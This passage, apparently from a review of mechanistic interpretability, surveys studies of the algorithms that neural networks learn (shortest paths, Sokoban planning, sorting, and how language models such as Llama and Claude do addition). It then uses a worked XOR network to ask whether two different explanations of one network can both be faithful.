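where a node also counts as its own neighbour, at distance 0. Suppose the source has a link of length 4 to A and one of length 1 to B, and a link of length 2 joins A and B. The first round gives A a distance of 4 and B a distance of 1. The second lowers A's distance to 3, by way of B.

In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer graph network to produce the distances after two rounds. They penalised large weights and trained on only a few graphs of up to six nodes each, but the network also worked on graphs of up to 200 nodes. Their circuit-finding tool, also called MINAR, estimates how much each connection affects the output, then builds a circuit from complete routes between input and output. It found a circuit that uses 10 of the network's 18,240 connections. On its own, this circuit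 had a test error of 0.055, slightly lower than the full network's 0.058. Removing the circuit from the network raised the error to about 21,900.

The circuit is the smallest that can perform Bellman-Ford in this design, which is excellent evidence that the network runs the algorithm but weak evidence that it rediscovered it. The researchers built the minimum over neighbours into the network and gave it one layer per round, so it had little more than addition to learn. Nerem and colleagues had already proved that such a network must learn Bellman-Ford if it trains on suitable examples with this kind of penalty.

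The training signal can reveal even more of the algorithm. The researchers also studied a network trained on seven tasks from CLRS-30, a benchmark based on a standard algorithms textbook. The benchmark includes *hints*, which record an algorithm's intermediate states and can serve as extra training targets. A network that learns to reproduce them is imitating the algorithm, so finding those states inside it shows that the training worked. It would count as rediscovery only if the network had trained on final answers alone and could have computed them in other ways. Imitation can also fail. The network's test accuracy was 98 per cent on breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level, but 36 per cent on depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another.

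### Planning in a box-pushing game

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network that had much less help. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal values over from one move to the next. It learned by trial and error from rewards, with no built-in search procedure and no examples of plans.

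The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, called path channels here, high numbers mark where a box or the player will move, often in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, the network solved 57.6 per cent fewer puzzles. It solved 10.5 per cent fewer when they erased the other 37 channels, and 41.3 per cent fewer when they erased 37 path channels chosen at random. The researchers could make the player take a different move in 88 per cent of cases by changing the numbers in the path channels.

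The weights between channels show how the network makes a plan. Some weights start a path at each box and each target, and others extend it one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Walls produce negative numbers that travel back along a path and erase it, so another path can replace it. If two paths for a box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. In one puzzle, both paths stayed active when the researchers removed the weights responsible for this suppression.

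This is recognisably bidirectional search, a textbook method that works from both ends of a problem. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already suggested this using probes, which are weaker evidence than weights. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of weights in four more networks. The match is rough, though. A textbook search keeps a list of visited positions and compares path lengths, whereas this network extends many paths at once and tends to choose short ones because they connect first. The explanation is also incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear meaning.

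### Turning networks into programs

All these accounts required researchers to guess an algorithm and look for it. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the process for small recurrent networks with a method called MIPS. It searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies that network's weights without changing its outputs. Next, it groups the network's internal states into clusters and tries to label them with bits or whole numbers. Finally, it looks for the shortest formulas that lead from one state to the next and produces a Python program.

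For adding two binary numbers, MIPS found four clusters, which represent two bits, and these formulas:

new digit = 1 if *carry* + *x* + *y* is odd, otherwise 0

new carry = 1 if *carry* + *x* + *y* is more than 1, otherwise 0

This is the ripple-carry adder, the binary version of the column addition taught in school. To add 11 and 01 (3 and 1), it starts on the right, where 1 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 1 + 0 plus the carried 1 also gives 0 and carries 1, so the answer is 100, or 4.

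The simplification matters because a network can store familiar quantities in an unfamiliar form. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, the unsimplified program contained constants such as 198 and 483 and mixed its five variables at every step. The simplified program stored the last five numbers and added them up.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, or 52 per cent. The language model GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. Michaud and colleagues had excluded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the 52 per cent measures how often MIPS could extract a program from a network that had learned its task. Many of the tasks MIPS solved were simple, such as repeating the number from three steps earlier. It extracted a program for addition modulo 3, but not for any modulus from 4 to 8.

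Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. Sometimes the clusters were too noisy, so a few entries in the table of states were wrong and no simple formula fitted. In other cases the network used continuous quantities, which MIPS can't represent, instead of separate states. It did this when it had to report which number had appeared most often.

The recovered programs match the networks' states from one input to the next, but they don't show how a network computes each update, because MIPS replaces that calculation with the shortest formula that gives the same result. A loop is also less surprising here than in a transformer, since a recurrent network processes its inputs one at a time.

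### What longer inputs reveal

Michaud and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that the extracted adder is correct for binary numbers of any length. To check a network itself, researchers usually have to test it on inputs longer than those in training. We would expect it to keep working if it has learned a general procedure, and to fail if it relies on patterns that hold only in the training data.

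A network's errors can also suggest which intermediate quantity it computes. Liu and colleagues tested transformers on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Accuracy fell when the number of 1s was unusual for the training data. This suggests that the networks counted the 1s and had learned whether a count was odd or even only for familiar counts. An LSTM, which updates its state after each bit, made no errors on these sequences or on longer ones.

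But a network can use a general algorithm and still fail on long inputs. An associative scan needs another layer each time the sequence doubles in length, so any network that uses one will eventually run out of layers. The Sokoban network was trained on 10 × 10 boards, and its plans faded on a 40 × 40 board because the signal was too weak to sustain long paths. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a puzzle of that size.

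A network can also pass a test without having learned the textbook algorithm. He and colleagues trained a second graph network to find shortest distances and to report which nodes are reachable within two steps, a task usually done by breadth-first search. It classified every node correctly in a test with graphs of up to 200 nodes. But its circuit worked out reachability from the network's internal value for the distance, not from a separate search. It multiplied that value by −0.29 and added 2.65, so a node counted as reachable if the value was below about 9. Longer links should therefore make the network reject nodes that are within two steps, which breadth-first search would never do. The test didn't expose this difference, even though it included large graphs.

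Sorting shows why performance on longer inputs is only an indirect test of which algorithm a network has learned. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. The networks output the smallest number first and then repeatedly find the next larger one, much like selection sort, which picks the smallest remaining item at each step. All of them sorted 16-number lists perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted these lists perfectly, and the others got almost every list wrong.

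In the *single-stage* networks, which don't need the second layer, attention spreads over several numbers slightly larger than the current one, and later parts of the network select one of them. In the *two-stage* networks, the first attention layer appears to supply an upper limit, and the second attends to the next number below it. When the researchers forced the second layer to attend to a different number, the network output that number almost every time. Changing which number the first layer attended to moved the second layer's attention in the same direction, although the effect levelled off for distant targets.

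The random starting weights determined which solution a network learned. When the starting weights in both layers had a scale of 0.01, 26 per cent of networks learned the two-stage solution. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased that share to 100 per cent, and raising the first layer's scale to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero.

Only the two-stage networks could sort much longer lists. Longer lists drawn from the same range contain more numbers that are close together, and single-stage networks confuse close numbers. On the related task of finding the smallest number in a list, two-stage networks did worse than single-stage ones on long lists because they made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum. In both tasks, the outcome depended on whether the patterns a network handled badly became more common as lists grew. Researchers can test for such weaknesses without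 longer inputs, since the single-stage sorters already fail on short lists of consecutive numbers.

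## Do large language models add the way people are taught to?

Language models learn from ordinary text, which contains both sums and explanations of how to do them. The usual school method is column addition, which works on digits from right to left. For 36 + 59, we add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1. Then we add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95.

Many models can't easily follow these steps because they don't receive separate digits. They read and write text in tokens, pieces that can hold a whole word or several digits. Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000. To add 36 and 59, it receives each number as one token and has to produce the token for 95 in one step. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports that the model is about 99 per cent accurate on sums with three-digit answers.

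### Many simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama3-8B and three other models, the largest with 70 billion weights. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than one general algorithm or a table of memorised sums.

To find which parts of Llama3-8B are involved in arithmetic, the researchers gave it a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the output of one part at a time with that part's output for a different problem. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt. There, hidden units in the second half of the model produced the answer. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to achieve most of the model's performance.

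Many of these units respond to a recognisable pattern. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others are active in different cases, such as when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many units raise the score of 158, though no single unit is enough to determine the answer.

The researchers sorted 91 per cent of the important units into types of rule. Removing all the units of one type lowered accuracy on the problems the rule covers from 95 per cent to an average of 66 per cent, and had less effect on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 units per layer whose rules applied to a given problem brought accuracy close to zero. Removing such units had the same effect early in training, so the rules probably didn't replace an earlier algorithm.

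Nikankin and colleagues found that more rules applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, although a collection of unrelated rules might be expected to fail where it has gaps. On the problems it got wrong, the rules gave the right answer slightly less support in total. The types reflect patterns that people find easy to recognise, as the researchers acknowledge, so the sorting could have missed a structure that the units share.

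### Waves in the number symbols

Other researchers did find a common structure. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7 per cent accuracy. They then broke each layer's contribution to the scores into waves over the possible answers.

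For 15 + 93, one layer raised the scores of all even numbers, while others raised those of numbers close to 108. Waves with long periods gave the approximate size of the answer, and waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 helped pick out the exact number. Removing the long waves from every layer cut accuracy to 5.9 per cent, while removing the short ones instead cut it to 27.1 per cent. The errors were consistent with these roles. Without long waves in the hidden layers, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

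The short waves came from training on text. The same model trained only on sums, from random starting weights, didn't develop them. It reached 94.4 per cent accuracy and was often wrong by one. GPT-2-small, a smaller version, reached only 54 per cent this way, but 100 per cent when the researchers gave it the number embeddings of a model trained on text. Networks that learn modular addition develop waves from the sums alone, but ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a network can get close to the answer using only the size of the numbers. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), language models in general represent numbers with such waves. In models trained only on addition, how the text is split into tokens determines whether waves appear.

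Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a specific form for these representations. They studied three models, mainly GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model represents a number *a* by combining

*a*, cos(360° × *a*/*T*) and sin(360° × *a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The numbers therefore lie on four circles and along a line, which together form a generalised helix. On the circle with period 10, 36 lies at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of every number ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add this way on all the circles, and identified the method as the Clock.

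They tested the helix by copying only this part of a number's representation into a run with a different number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score 86 per cent as much as copying the whole representation did. A polynomial curve with the same number of terms reached 37 per cent. They also found that in GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

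However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. As in the small networks, the evidence suggests that the language models' intermediate quantities match those of the Clock algorithm, but it does not prove that the models use the algorithm.

### 36 + 59 in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's hidden layers using 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than the original units. They then traced which features influenced the answer and found two main paths.

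One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

In column addition, carrying the 1 makes the answer 95 rather than 85. Neither path carries a 1, so that difference depends on the estimate. The estimate must be accurate to within 5, because if it were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85.

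Language models do make such errors. Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a wrong sum, the error was always a multiple of 10. But a pupil who forgets to carry also answers 85, so these errors don't rule out column addition.

The last-digit path resembles school arithmetic in one respect, in that the model seems to have memorised that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. It also uses this fact outside explicit sums. The feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

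### The model's description of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is column addition. But when the researchers traced the one-word answer, they found the same two paths as before.

Anthropic attributes the mismatch between how the model adds and how it says it adds to differences in how it learned to do each. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it developed its internal paths for adding because they produced right answers during training. It would probably have given the same explanation whatever those paths were, so the explanation is weak evidence of how it adds. Anthropic compares this with people, who don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

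The tracing method could still have missed a carry. It gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. The experiment on journal years supports the last-digit path, but it doesn't rule out other contributions to the answer.

### Do the accounts conflict?

A rule such as "both numbers are even" describes part of a wave with period 2, and a rule for results between 150 and 180 resembles one crest of a much longer wave. Hidden units that look like separate rules when we examine them one at a time could therefore look like waves when we examine them together. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found units in Llama-3.1-8B that fit both descriptions.

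The researchers asked the model questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle with 12 positions and could find the answer by adding angles on that circle. When the researchers copied the relevant internal values from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum (14 for six months after August) or that sum plus 100 more than 60 per cent of the time.

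Most of the addition takes place in 28 hidden units in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer. They fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One unit with period 10 responds both to seven hours after 06:00 and to seventeen hours after 16:00. Taken alone, this looks like a rule about last digits. But each unit in a group also pushes the result in some direction on the group's circle, and the pushes add up to the direction of the right answer. Removing the 28 units lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

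The rough-size and last-digit paths in Claude fit this picture too, since long waves could provide the rough size and short waves the last digit. The accounts differ on which parts of the model compute the answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute the exact digit mainly to attention, while two other papers, one by Kantamneni and Tegmark and one by Feucht and colleagues, find that hidden units compute the sum. But some late attention heads in GPT-J take the finished sum from earlier hidden layers and pass it to the output. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, removing waves from its attention layers would damage the answer even if those layers don't compute it.

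None of the accounts is complete, and the figures for how much they explain come from different tests:

- Nikankin and colleagues report that their circuit accounts for 96 per cent of Llama3-8B's performance. This shows that they found the right parts, but not that their rules describe those parts correctly, because the real units were still doing the work.
- Kantamneni and Tegmark set a harder test by replacing the inputs to GPT-J's most important units with values from their wave formula. This gave about 75 per cent of the performance obtained with the real values.
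- Feucht and colleagues kept only their 28 units in layer 18 and removed the rest of that layer's hidden units. Accuracy fell from 95 to 86 per cent, mostly on sums of two large numbers, but every other layer remained intact.
- Lindsey and colleagues give no overall figure for addition.

The wave account is also strongest for addition. In GPT-J, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the units important for each operation were important for that operation alone. "Bag of heuristics" may therefore fairly describe arithmetic as a whole, even if the rules for addition are more systematic than the name suggests.

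### Carrying in longer sums

Carrying matters more when a model writes a long answer one digit at a time, because it writes the leftmost digit first, and that digit may depend on a carry from the far right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model from 2025, as it added three ten-digit numbers.

They propose that the model estimates the carry into a column from all the columns to its right at once. If the digits in those columns add up to *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, starting with the nearest, the estimated quantity is

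Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

The carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For the tens column of 36 + 59, Φ is 15/10 = 1.5, so the carry is 1. For the hundreds column of 348 + 251, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, so the carry is 0. Adding 252 instead of 251 raises Φ to exactly 1, so the carry becomes 1. A small error in the estimate of Φ can therefore change the carry if Φ is close to a whole number.

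Wen and colleagues found that the model's mistakes did cluster where Φ was close to a whole number. A formula that adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 to Φ explained 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate. With this much noise, the carry would be wrong about 42 per cent of the time when Φ is 0.99, 2 per cent when it is 0.9, and almost never when it is 0.5.

The researchers could also read the carry from the model's last layer with 97 per cent accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because they could also read the column's own sum and the answer digit there, and the carry follows from those two. In a more informative test, they combined the column sum and the carry read from the model to produce corrected digits, and 86.7 per cent of these were right. Supplying the true carry raised this to 96.0 per cent, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5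 per cent, so the carry is the less reliable of the two.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) suggests instead that models look only one column ahead when they estimate a carry. The two proposals make different predictions for 340 + 250 and 348 + 251. In both sums, the tens digits add to 9, so a model that looks one column ahead should treat the hundreds digit the same way. If the model estimates Φ with noise, it should make many more mistakes on the second sum.

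School addition uses column sums and carries, so Qwen3-4B may be closer to the school method than the models that answer in one token. But Qwen3-4B works from left to right and seems to estimate each carry directly instead of passing it from column to column. Even models that read 347 as one symbol may treat its digits separately. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work by Baeumel and colleagues that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in such models.

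Training can also produce an explicit carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication represented the carry into each position when its training data had a suitable format. According to the paper, this is consistent with the results on large language models, because the text those models were trained on never required them to carry systematically.

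None of these studies covers the strongest models of 2026. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms, and that models which split numbers into single digits need extra steps.

### Written working and calculators

All these results concern answers a model gives without showing its working. If it first writes that 6 + 9 is 15 and that it carries 1, it can read the carry back from its own text when it adds the tens. It is then following column addition in its written steps, even if it finds 6 + 9 with a memorised rule, so the description that was wrong for the one-word answer could be accurate here. To check, one could change the written carry from 1 to 0 and see whether the answer changes from 95 to 85.

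A model can also send the sum to a calculator or write a short program. It then only has to pass on the right numbers and copy the result, so we can't tell from a correct answer how the network itself adds.

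## Can two different algorithms both be faithful explanations of one network?

Wu and colleagues resolved much of the dispute over permutation networks by finding one structure underlying both accounts. Other rival explanations are harder to merge. Two algorithms with different intermediate steps can pass the same tests on the same network, as we can see in a network small enough to check by hand.

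The network computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1. It has four hidden units:

P = ReLU(*a* + *b*), Q = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), R = ReLU(*a* − *b*), S = ReLU(*b* − *a*)

It answers 1 if the score P − 2Q + 2R + 2S is above 1.5, and 0 otherwise.

| *a*, *b* | P | Q | R | S | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
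| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the *not-both* account, the network computes whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), and outputs 1 if OR is true and AND is false. Q encodes AND. P, R and S together encode OR, because P + 2R + 2S is at least 2 when OR is true and 0 when it is false.

On the *one-alone* account, R shows whether only *a* is 1, S shows whether only *b* is 1, and the network outputs 1 if either is true. P and Q have no role in this account.

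Both accounts pass every interchange intervention. For example, if we run the network on (0, 1) but copy Q from (1, 1), AND becomes true and the not-both account predicts 0. The score falls to 1, so the network answers 0, as predicted. If we copy S from (0, 0) instead, the one-alone account predicts 0, and the score is again 1. Yet the accounts differ on what R represents and whether Q matters.

### Counting the explanations

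*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) searched for all such explanations in a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of three units. Its first strategy was to try every part of the network as a circuit, keep those that computed XOR on their own, and look for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched each unit's values. The second was to start with an algorithm and look for groups of units that passed every interchange intervention.

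The first strategy found 85 circuits, with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total (the paper's overview figure gives 25). The total is large partly because a unit's values can often be divided in several ways. For example, P can be 0, 1 or 2. If we count both 1 and 2 as "on", P computes OR, but if we count only 2, it computes AND.

For the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms, the not-both and one-alone methods. Both passed, in a total of 159 places in the network, so at least two different algorithms fit this one network. The researchers' totals overstate how many different algorithms fit, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations.

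They then varied the size of the hidden layers from two units to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid match between an algorithm and a group of units, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that used 70 per cent or more of the network.

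Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of interpretations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### When the map does the work

The explanations above match whole units to the variables of an algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction also allows a map that first transforms a layer's values, for example by rotating the axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task will match almost any network that solves it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

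- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different values in every layer.
- In every layer, there are internal values that lead to each possible answer.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Because every input produces distinct values in a layer, a map can compute any of the algorithm's variables from those values. After an intervention, it can also insert whatever values make the rest of the network output the answer the algorithm requires, in which case the map is doing the computation that we attribute to the network.

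Suppose someone claims that our XOR network copies *a* into its hidden layer and then compares the copy with *b*. The four rows of the table are all different, so an unrestricted map can change *a* from 0 to 1 by detecting the row for (0, 1) and replacing it with the row for (1, 1). The network then outputs 0, as the claim predicts, but only because the map specified which row to insert.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They trained a small network to take two pairs of items and answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm they tested checks each pair separately, then compares the results. With linear maps, the network matched this algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but with a flexible map it matched almost perfectly in every layer. Even when the network had random weights, the most flexible map predicted more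 than 80 per cent of the answers after interventions.

The researchers also tested language models with 31 to 410 million weights on the kind of name-prediction task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2. The algorithm first identifies the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models, whose weights were random. This result goes beyond the theorem, because these models can't do the task. The match must come from the map, since an untrained model has not learned any algorithm.

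One reply is to allow only linear maps, which rules out the copy-and-compare algorithm in our XOR network. With a linear map, the score after an intervention is the sum of two numbers, one from the input that supplies *a* and one from the input that supplies *b*. The score would have to be above 1.5 in the two cases where *a* and *b* differ, but not in the two where they are equal. This is impossible, because the two scores in the first pair of cases add up to the same total as the two in the second. But linear maps still allow both the not-both and the one-alone accounts, which don't even need a rotation.

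There is some evidence for restricting the maps to linear ones. In the language model with 410 million weights, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues could not give a formal reason for preferring linear maps, which were sometimes more accurate than the model itself and so may also compute part of the answer. Networks also don't always store information linearly. A linear map can pick out the plane that contains a circle in modular addition, so the circles are not a problem, but it can't isolate the angle.

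### Judging a network by one part

Researchers often infer an algorithm from a single attention pattern or weight matrix. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using bracket matching, where a network has to continue sequences such as "[ ]". The textbook method keeps a list called a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing the latest one when its closing bracket arrives. Other researchers had found attention patterns that resembled a stack, focusing on the last unmatched opening bracket.

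Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer doesn't need this pattern. They assumed that its first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Under some further technical conditions, such a network can be right at every length only if each matched pair cancels out in the second attention layer. In "[()", for example, the round brackets cancel, leaving the square bracket to be closed. If they didn't, enough added round pairs would outweigh the square bracket. Many attention patterns meet this condition, including one that gives every position equal weight.

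The researchers then trained two-layer transformers from 40 sets of random starting weights. Transformers of this kind predicted at least 97 per cent of closing brackets correctly, but their attention patterns differed almost as much as random ones. By the researchers' measure, the average difference was 2.20 for transformers given information about position and 2.27 for those without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. It fell to 0.24 in networks with one version of the simple first layer from the proof, so how much the patterns vary depends partly on the network's design.

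Like the Clock and Pizza dispute, this result concerns different networks that solve the same task, so it doesn't show that a single network has two faithful explanations. But it does show that an attention pattern is weak evidence for or against a stack. Wen and colleagues also proved that transformers computing different functions can share a weight matrix. Their criticism doesn't apply to methods that examine how all the parts work together. In our XOR network, someone who looked only at R and S would favour the one-alone account, while someone who looked only at Q would favour the other.

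### Choosing the simplest explanation

If several explanations pass, we could choose the simplest, but which one is simplest can depend on whether we count units or operations. In the XOR network, the one-alone account needs two hidden units and the not-both account needs four. If we instead count each AND, OR and NOT as one operation, the one-alone account takes five and the not-both account takes four. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one.

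Compact proofs, which measure simplicity by the computation an explanation saves, don't help with XOR either, because checking all four inputs is already quick.

Simplifying a network can also hide part of what it does. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep. They simplified the second attention layer by keeping only the few directions in which its internal values varied most. Researchers often use this kind of simplification to look for structure, including the circles in modular addition.

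With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. With eight directions, the simplified version did poorly at some nesting depths just beyond those in training, while the original succeeded at them. The main directions captured coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but missed finer ones that the network needed for new cases.

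An explanation based on a simplified network can also overestimate how well the original performs. When Friedman and colleagues made each position attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, the simplified network matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

Models trained on Java code showed similar gaps. In one model, simplifying a single attention head, apparently an induction head, left 75 per cent of the correct predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61 per cent in programming languages the model had not seen. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a possible reason. A network in that study could identify an easy feature perfectly from only the two main directions of its internal values, but it needed at least four to identify a harder feature better than chance.

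### Testing on new inputs

These results suggest that an explanation should also predict what a network does on unfamiliar inputs. This requirement would expose some overly flexible maps. For example, Sutter and colleagues found that one map failed on names that were not in the map's own training data.

XOR has only four inputs, but our network also accepts numbers between 0 and 1. If it treats them as noisy versions of 0 and 1, it should answer 1 to (0.7, 0.3) and 0 to (0.4, 0). It does, with scores of 1.8 and 1.2. Both inputs set R to 0.4 and S to 0. The one-alone account uses only these two units, so it can't explain why the answers differ and is not a complete explanation of the network.

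The not-both account fails on a different pair of inputs. The network answers 1 to (1, 0.4) and 0 to (0.8, 0.6), although Q is 0.4 for both. If we set Q to 0, the network answers 1 to both, so OR must be true for both. AND must also have the same value for both because Q does, so the account predicts the same answer for both inputs.

The only explanation left is the formula for the score, which uses quantities instead of true-or-false values. It is accurate everywhere, but it only describes the network's weights. Whether to reject the two simpler accounts depends on whether we care about inputs between 0 and 1.

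### Defining a faithful explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that the internal values it predicts at each layer match the network's on a given set of inputs.

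We can apply this definition to the XOR network on its four basic inputs. The not-both account doesn't distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0), so we can't use it to predict whether R or S is active. The one-alone account doesn't distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1), so we can't use it to predict P or Q. If we use each account to predict all four units as accurately as possible, the not-both account explains 76 per cent of the variation in their values and the one-alone account explains 41 per cent.

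However, we can divide P and Q by 4 and multiply their outgoing weights by 4 without changing any of the network's answers. The figures then become 40 per cent for the not-both account and 91 per cent for the one-alone account. To rank the two accounts, we also need a reason to measure the units on one scale rather than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that interpretation always requires choosing a level of precision and a way to measure it.

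They nevertheless argue that every network that generalises has one ideal explanation, which other explanations approximate to varying degrees. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from true. In their version, a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its internal structure didn't reflect the structure of the task. It would also be a miracle if a badly wrong explanation succeeded in predicting the network's internal values.

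This is a good reason to think that a successful explanation is at least partly right, but a weaker reason to think that it is the only one, because two different explanations can be equally successful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition as an example of a faithful explanation. It accurately predicts many of the network's internal values, but later researchers still disagreed about how the network multiplies.

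### Different explanations for different purposes

The last reply is to accept several explanations. Williams and colleagues argue for this from philosophers' definition of a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. Mechanisms can contain other mechanisms. One neuroscientist may treat the firing of a neuron as a step in a larger process, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Both explanations can be right because they describe different levels.

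Some explanations of the XOR network seem to conflict but are compatible because they describe it at different levels. For example, we can describe the network in terms of true-or-false values, the numbers in its units, or the electronics that compute those numbers. But the not-both and one-alone accounts describe the network at the same level and give R different roles, so we can't reconcile them this way.

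We could still keep both accounts because they are useful for different things. From the one-alone account, we learn that we can delete P and Q if the inputs are always 0 or 1. We can use the not-both account to make the network always answer 0 by changing a single unit, since setting Q to 1 keeps the score below 1.5 for all four inputs. The copy-and-compare account helps with neither task, so we would reject it by this standard.

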